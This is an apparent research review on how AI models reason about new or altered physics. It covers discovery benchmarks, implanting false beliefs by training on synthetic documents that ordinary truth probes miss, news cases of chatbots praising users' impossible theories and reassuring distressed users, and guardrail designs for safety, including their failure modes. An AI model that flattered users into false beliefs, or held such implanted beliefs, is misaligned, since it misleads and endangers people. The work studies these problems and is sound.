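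Other results from the same study are evidence against the idea that the models refuse to believe the altered laws. In an easier version of the task, the model receives both the original and altered formulas and has to determine which one holds. Given the same kind of fixed data, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 88.3% of the altered laws, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 96.7%. A model that considered the altered laws almost impossible would have rejected them here too. Zhao and colleagues also used 24 relations from papers published after the models' training data ended, which the models are unlikely to have memorized. Altering these relations still lowered GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 20.8% to 9.7%, probably because the alterations make the formulas more complicated.

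Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took 118 problems from current research, added a new term to a published formula in each, and let 14 models query a simulator that followed the altered formula. They measured familiarity separately, by first checking whether each model could reproduce the published formula from a list of its variables alone. All 14 could do so for 11 of the formulas, and none could for 46.

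| Familiarity of the published formula | Runs that recovered the published part | Runs that recovered the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| All models knew it | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model knew it | 61% | 12–13% |

Familiarity with the old law helped models recover the old part of the altered law, but made almost no difference to whether they found the new part. This suggests that attachment to the old law wasn't the main obstacle, since models should otherwise have done worst on the laws they knew best. It doesn't prove that prior knowledge is harmless, because the familiar formulas may also be simpler, which could hide some harm from familiarity. In one task, based on the law for how light dims as it passes through a substance, all 14 models recovered the textbook formula and none found the addition. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of familiarity. GPT-6 recovered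 the whole altered law in 42% of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini in none.

These comparisons suggest that the models' main weakness is thinking of the altered law themselves. They usually accept it once someone states it. In Bayesian terms, the law is missing from the few hypotheses they consider, and raising the probabilities of those hypotheses would not add it.

Poor choice of experiments also hurts performance. When researchers selected eight observations for it, GPT-6 Astra found a formula that predicted accurately for 65.3% of the altered recent relations. When it chose its own experiments, it found one for only 30.6% within eight steps.

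The work above infers a model's prior from its successes and failures. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measure it more directly in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before and after showing a model the evidence, they ask it many times how likely a hypothesis is, on a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and average each set of answers. They used ordinary datasets, on subjects from archaeology to mortgages, but the same method in a world with altered physics could distinguish a model that considers a law impossible from one that never thought of it.

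### Giving up a theory without replacing it

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first teaches each model a theory, then lets it find that the theory fails. The test world contains 36 objects in five areas, and an introduction teaches that each object acts independently at its own rate. This holds exactly for the introduction's examples, but elsewhere several objects can secretly be one individual that takes turns acting through each of them. Each area shows a different symptom with a plausible local explanation, so a model has to combine evidence from several areas to find the common cause.

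On average, the 11 models withdrew the theory in their notes in 46.1% of the runs in which they had to work out the explanation themselves. They did not propose hidden individuals in any of those runs. Unlike Kuhn's scientists, who keep a failing theory until they have another, these models often abandoned one with nothing to replace it. In effect, they moved their confidence to the catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has formulated yet, but could not then formulate a new theory.

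A written description of the hidden law told the models what kind of law to look for, but not its details or where to look. When the models had to collect the evidence themselves, the description roughly tripled the number of interventions, from 5.0 to 14.8 per run, but added only about one of the 18 findings available in the world.

Two newer systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings when running in their own companies' agent software, compared with 3.5 for the other models on the same worlds. Without a description of the law, Fable 5.1 restated the problem in new variables in five of its eight runs, but neither system proposed the hidden individuals. When Li and colleagues tripled the budget to 600 actions and supplied both the description and collected evidence, Fable 5.1 correctly predicted the result of an experiment it had never seen.

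Models also leave evidence unused in more ordinary research. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined agents in eight fields, mostly in chemistry and materials science, over more than 25,000 runs. In 68% of the records analysed, the agent collected a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in only 26% it changed a belief because a result had refuted it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind today's best, and Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records. The tasks involved no altered physics, so disbelief in strange laws can't explain these failures.

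*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents analysing data from which the researchers had removed or reversed the evidence for the right answer. The agents often noticed the change but gave their original answer anyway. Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was removed. One possible cause, suggested by *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that an agent working towards a single objective tends to discard anomalous results because they don't help with that objective.

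It is unclear how much improving the software around a model would help with this. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the software, and 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of additional software, and each added less than half a finding. One made the model list and test rival accounts, which greatly reduced the number of runs without any intervention but hardly increased discovery. The results in *EvoSCM* (2026) are more encouraging. Agents that had to keep an explicit causal model of their beliefs and revise it as results came in explained and predicted better than agents that did not.

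### Training a model to believe false physics

Researchers can also try to change what a model believes by retraining it. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 false claims, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried training models on synthetic documents, stating a claim in a prompt, and directly editing the part of the network that seemed to store the original fact.

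One of their indirect questions was how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its ovens, which wear out faster at higher temperatures. They challenged the model's belief by asking it to criticise a text containing the claim, giving it more time to reason, and having another model argue against the claim. They examined its internal activity with *truth probes*, simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false.

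Stating a false claim in the prompt affected the model's indirect reasoning, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Editing the model directly mostly failed to affect even its reasoning. Training it on documents worked best, and many of the resulting false beliefs survived argument and long reflection. Ordinary truth probes classified these beliefs as true. A stricter probe, trained on other implanted claims, still identified most of the false ones, but missed some very plausible claims about recent events.

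Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law, remained brittle, probably because a model has learned thousands of other facts that depend on the inverse square law. For example, Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under an inverse square law, a planet's year grows with distance to the power 1.5, which gives Saturn a year of about 29 Earth years, as astronomers observe. Under an inverse cube law, the year grows with the square of the distance, so Saturn's would last about 91 Earth years. The new documents repeatedly state the cube law but leave the model's knowledge of Saturn, the tides and spaceflight in place. That knowledge is evidence against the cube law when something prompts the model to check it.

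This resistance is mostly good. A correct replacement for Newton's law would still have to predict that Saturn takes 29 Earth years to orbit the Sun, as general relativity does, so it would not run into the same contradictions. The protection is weaker when a claim has little connection to anything else the model has learned. Someone trying to deceive an AI about physics would be more likely to succeed by inventing a plausible result from a recent experiment than by denying the inverse square law.

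### Chatbots that endorse false breakthroughs

Conversation can at least get a chatbot to say that physics is wrong, which retraining struggles to do. In July 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a 30-year-old man who asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. The chatbot told him the theory was sound, and when he showed signs of distress, it assured him he was fine. He went into hospital twice with manic episodes.

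The following month *The New York Times* described a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks developing a supposed new mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested that the work could lead to a levitation beam and a force-field vest. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He gave up the idea after describing it to Google's Gemini, which said the chance of it being true was close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

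A broad prior does not easily explain that last result, because Gemini's knowledge of physics was the same in both cases and only the conversation had changed. In a 2026 study by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, models under social pressure also withdrew basic facts, such as the roundness of the Earth. The chatbots were going along with the user, and praise given for that reason is almost no evidence that a theory is sound. If a chatbot praises nine out of ten amateur theories whether or not they are sound, its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1.

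Careful reasoning makes models less likely to endorse false claims, but they still do. In BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, models were asked to prove competition theorems that had been altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. These systems date from 2025, and two newspaper cases can't show how common the failure was even then. But the cases do show that an AI can be far too ready to endorse impossible physics in conversation. In other tests, AI systems have been too slow to discover altered physics by experiment.

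### Why a proof can settle what an experiment can't

AI systems have contradicted expert expectations and been right, most clearly in mathematics. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on, with a new algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each mentioning three variables, is satisfied. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis the time needed would still grow exponentially with n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that.

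The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Nobody therefore had to decide whether to trust the AI. The system also didn't need a broad prior, because an AI can look for an algorithm that it thinks almost certainly doesn't exist. If it finds one, the proof will convince both the AI and everyone else.

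The difference from physics arises because possible errors limit how strong evidence can be. Suppose a researcher had given the refutation one chance in a million, and thought the checks would pass a false theorem once in a trillion cases. The evidence could then be worth up to a trillion to one, enough to bring the odds to a million to one in favour. Now suppose a physicist gives a new law the same one chance in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an undetected fault. A single experiment, however striking its result, can raise the odds only to about one to 1,000.

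Computer-checked proofs can still mislead people, most obviously if the formal statement doesn't mean what its readers think. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so people can examine it closely, and they can rerun the check on another machine with little effort.

A proof checker can help with the mathematical part of physics. It could confirm that an AI's new theory implies that neutrinos travel faster than light, but someone would still have to measure their speed. No proof can show that a detector works, that a sample is pure, or that the theory's assumptions are true of nature.

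*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) describes how indirect the evidence in fundamental physics is. Physicists can't observe a Higgs boson or a dark matter particle directly, so they have to infer such things from noisy and incomplete measurements. A discovery is a statistically significant departure from what the best existing models predict. To work out those predictions, physicists simulate a long chain of random processes, from the first collision of two particles to the response of the detector. If the simulation is wrong at any point, an AI can reason correctly and still report a particle that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

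## Can an AI keep its beliefs open and still act cautiously?

A false discovery does little harm if people check it before they act on it. An AI could work the same way. It would update its beliefs as far as probability theory requires, even when the result contradicts accepted physics, but it would need more confidence before doing anything expensive or irreversible. It would not need a special rule for strange physics, because the stakes of an action already determine how probable a hypothesis must be to justify that action.

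### Testing a free-energy machine

Suppose an inventor claims to have a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. A proper test costs $1,000, and a working machine would be worth $1 trillion. The expected gain from a test is roughly the probability that the machine works times $1 trillion.

| Probability that it works | Expected gain | Is the test worth $1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | $1 | No |
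| 10⁻⁹ | $1,000 | Just breaks even |
| 10⁻⁸ | $10,000 | Yes |

An AI that gives the machine a 10⁻¹² chance of working should ignore it at first. If a demonstration then raises that chance 10,000-fold, to 10⁻⁸, the AI should pay for the test, even though it is still 99.999999% sure that the machine doesn't work.

If a useless machine passes one test in 1,000 through error or trickery, a single pass raises the probability that the machine works from 10⁻⁸ to only about 10⁻⁵. The AI should then pay for another test. Four independent passes would bring the odds to 10,000 to 1 in favour. Because a useless machine nearly always fails the first test, the expected cost of the series is $1,000 × (1 + 1/1,000 + …), or about $1,001, compared with $1,000 for one test.

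Replacing a country's power stations with these machines takes far more confidence. If the replacement gains G when the machines work and loses L when they don't, its expected value is positive only if the probability that they work is above L / (G + L). With a gain of $1 trillion and a loss of $10 trillion, that is about 91%. The AI should keep testing well beyond this point, since another $1,000 spent on testing is tiny compared with a 9% chance of losing $10 trillion.

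The scheme fails if the inventor can claim any value for the machine. If the prior is 10⁻¹² and the inventor claims the machine is worth $10³⁰, the test has an expected gain of $10¹⁸ before there is any evidence. If the inventor adds that the offer expires tonight, then under the scheme the AI should replace the power stations without a test, because the probability threshold for replacing them has fallen to 10⁻¹⁷. Capping the value, as bounded utility does, prevents this. With a cap of $10¹², no claim can justify spending $1,000 on a possibility less likely than one in a billion.

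A cap can also be too low for the AI's priors. Suppose that free evidence, such as reports and demonstrations, can favour a working machine by at most a million to one. An AI with a prior below 10⁻¹⁵ and a cap of $10¹² would then never pay for the first test, even if the machine works.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Expected-value calculations rely on the AI's probabilities being about right. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that guards against errors in those probabilities. It updates a set of world-models by Bayes' rule, ranks them by probability, and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward under any of those models, and chooses the plan for which that lowest value is highest.

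Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to accepted physics, 6% to a law under which a certain experiment would destroy the laboratory, 3% to a law under which the experiment would reveal a new source of energy, and 1% to everything else. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only accepted physics. With β = 0.95, it also considers the dangerous law and refuses to run the experiment. With β = 0.98, it considers the beneficial law too but still refuses, because a good result in one model can't make up for a disaster in another.

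Strange physics can therefore stop this agent from acting much more easily than it can make it act. Promises of a trillion dollars or a googolplex of lives have no effect unless they hold in every model the agent keeps. For the same reason, it would not test the free-energy machine on its own initiative at a probability of 10⁻⁸.

To allow some exploration, the agent can defer to a *mentor*, which is a human or a policy known to be safe. The mentor then chooses the action. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

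Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognize with limited resources. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor is choosing, is at least

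1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a variant that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards, and c is the variant's prior divided by w. Nothing the agent sees before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the variant remains among the models the agent keeps. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The variant is much like the trap that Leike and Hutter used to stop AIXI from experimenting, except that here it makes the agent safer. Designers get this protection without listing the disasters they fear.

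But the guarantee weakens as w shrinks. Suppose c is 1/1,000 and the designer wants the chance of failure to be at most 1%. If the true world has a prior of 0.1, the agent may leave out at most a millionth of its total probability. If the prior is 10⁻¹², it may leave out at most 10⁻¹⁷. If the prior is zero, there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that evidence raises the probability of the true world. This would work for everyday features of the world, but a mentor who never runs unusual experiments produces no evidence for a law that shows up only in such experiments.

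The theorem also applies equally to disasters and breakthroughs. The first vaccination and the first nuclear chain reaction in a reactor were both unprecedented events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to its mentor, and it consults the mentor less and less often. Cohen and Hutter reply informally that a 99% pessimist could use patterns that are already 99% certain on the evidence, and that people very often overlook such patterns. That is plausible, but a new law of physics usually starts out far less certain.

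The results also assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's actual policy, and that the mentor can be trusted. The performance results put no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the stated performance, and the method is practical only for very simple sets of models.

### A predictor without goals

Developers can also assign belief and action to separate systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only answers questions. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another gives the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. The Scientist AI has no goals, and people decide what to do with its answers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that developers can direct growing capability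 into explanation instead of open-ended agency.

The design leaves a lot of room for new physics. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length, as in the universal prior, but no theory is too long to be considered. The training data also record most texts as claims that somebody made, not as facts. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system therefore doesn't have to accept the scientific consensus. If a thousand textbooks state that energy is conserved, the system must explain why people wrote that. The best explanation is probably that energy is conserved, but direct measurements could outweigh the books.

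However, a system without goals has no drive to run experiments. If two theories fit past observations equally well, it averages their predictions instead of testing which is true, as *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains. The 2025 proposal adds a generator that suggests experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is true. People would run them after a safety check.

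Information alone is a poor guide to whether to test the free-energy machine. If the machine has a 10⁻⁸ chance of working, even a perfect test provides only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits on average, whereas settling a question with even odds provides one bit. The generator would therefore rate the test as more than three million times less informative than settling a trivial question with even odds. Yet the test is worth ten times its price, so someone still has to take into account what a working machine would be worth.

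A physicist planning the test might also ask what the instruments would show if energy were not conserved. The answer is a conditional probability:

P(reading | premise) = P(reading and premise) / P(premise)

If the system gives the premise a probability of zero, the conditional probability of any answer is zero divided by zero, and every answer fits the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system with hidden aims could exploit this freedom, so they would have the system reject such questions. They would also allow it to reject premises below some small probability, especially if the answer could lead to harm. This is a sensible defence against trick questions, but it could also block serious ones. If the threshold were 10⁻⁹ and the system gave the physicist's premise a prior probability of 10⁻¹², the physicist would get no answer.

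### A bound that depends on the prior

A Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. But the real probability of harm depends on which theory is true, which nobody knows. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. The member with the correct theory might be outvoted, but if the committee adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than that member's.

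Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail uses only some of them. It lists the theories from most to least probable, and uses a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including that theory. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 0.9%, and α is 5%. The guardrail uses the first two but not the third, because the second makes up about 9% of the running total at that point (9 out of 99) and the third only about 0.9% (0.9 out of 99.9).

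Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest figure among the theories consulted. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05.

| Prior of the true theory | α must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0 | No value works |

The safety guarantee disappears if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose an experiment is harmless under accepted physics but would destroy the laboratory under a law that the designers excluded. No theory the guardrail uses predicts any danger, so it approves the experiment, even after small accidents. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have "nonzero prior weight".

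A tiny positive prior satisfies the theorem but makes the guardrail hard to use, because α must then be tiny too. With α at 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, almost any far-fetched theory that predicts a disaster can block an action. Bengio and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a simulation where an agent chose between the ten arms of a slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent, while with α close to 0 it rejected almost every action. The agent started with equal probabilities for 1,024 possible reward rules, so a 95% guarantee would have required α to be below about 1 in 20,000. The true rule was always among them, so the simulation did not show what happens when it is missing.

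Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are partial in a similar way.

The 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues prove that

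P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Some fraction of the possible predictors with about the same training error is dangerous. R is the largest such fraction at any level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

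In this theorem, whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on the Bayesian posterior, not on the real world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior may miss a hazard and that their theorems do not resolve this problem. If the posterior excluded the law that makes the experiment deadly, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could count as safe and still approve the experiment.

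In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, accordingly lists honest mistakes among the risks that the argument does not cover. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of how closely the predictor matches the posterior, but if the posterior is bad, a close match makes the system neither accurate nor safe.

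The framework also assumes that every future event follows a mechanism that has already governed some past event. This excludes processes with no past counterpart, though it could allow a constant of nature that drifts according to a fixed rule. The accuracy guarantee covers typical questions. Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor may be overconfident on rare ones, as scientists have been about theories that later failed under untested conditions. Questions about physics that seems impossible are likely to be rare.

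### Goals that depend on old physics

An AI that comes to believe in new physics may not know what its goals mean under that physics. Suppose its designers, wanting only to prevent explosions, told it never to let a power station release more energy than its fuel contains. The rule would also ban a free-energy machine, which has no fuel. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent has to work out what it should now maintain.

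De Blanc proposes to repair the goal by translating the new model into the old one. In a small test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible. The matches below come from the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the second position.

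| New position | Matching old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

After the change, the agent still has its original goal of standing at the right end. The other goal becomes ambiguous, and the map assigns the middle position half the value whether or not the designers would have wanted that.

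De Blanc suggests that programmers could prepare such translations for a family of models before switching the agent on. Those translations would not cover physics that nobody had thought of. He also describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models.

Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its beliefs about physics change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, the signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

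A Scientist AI could instead remain uncertain about what its instructions mean. Designers would describe harm in ordinary language, and the guardrail could block any action that counts as harmful under some plausible interpretation. This approach works better for prohibitions than for goals, because an agent pursuing a goal still needs a specific outcome to aim for.

### Keeping some questions out of an AI's thoughts

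Some hypotheses might be dangerous for an AI even to think through. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* sets out Yudkowsky's case for designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. An AI that tried to predict a hostile superintelligence might simulate one in enough detail for it to manipulate the AI. The AI might also decide that it is probably living in a simulation and start serving the simulators, or give in to blackmail from a being it had only imagined. A detailed model of an alien civilization might also contain conscious beings that could suffer. Yudkowsky adds that no known task for an AI with limited goals requires such thoughts.

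A commenter on the page finds this worry unconvincing, because an AI with enough computing power to run such simulations would probably already be reasoning about how to think. On this view, its designers would need it to judge its own robustness well anyway. Yudkowsky replies that he means a powerful AI whose goals keep it from using most of its abilities. A hostile mind inside it could be smaller and still do great damage, because nothing would restrain it.

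The ban makes the AI less accurate, which Arbital accepts. An advanced AI would naturally consider aliens when trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of them. Suppose an AI studies a star that dims strangely, and gives dust a probability of 90%, other natural causes 9.9% and alien structures 0.1%. It then finds evidence that is a million times more probable if the cause is alien than if it is natural. An unrestricted AI would become about 99.9% confident in the alien explanation. An AI whose designers had deliberately misspecified its model by excluding aliens would divide all its confidence between dust and the other natural causes, and might become nearly certain of whichever fitted the evidence less badly.

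A less drastic rule would let the AI notice that every permitted explanation fits the data badly and pass the question to people, without working out the forbidden explanation. The AI would need a way to check how well its hypotheses fit the data, like the one Evans and Moshonov proposed.

A ban on thinking about new physics would be much harder to defend than a ban on thinking about aliens. Aliens are relevant to very few laboratory results, but any unexplained reading might be evidence against an accepted law. Thinking about new physics is also less dangerous, because a simulated free-energy machine, unlike a simulated hostile mind, can't try to manipulate the AI running it.
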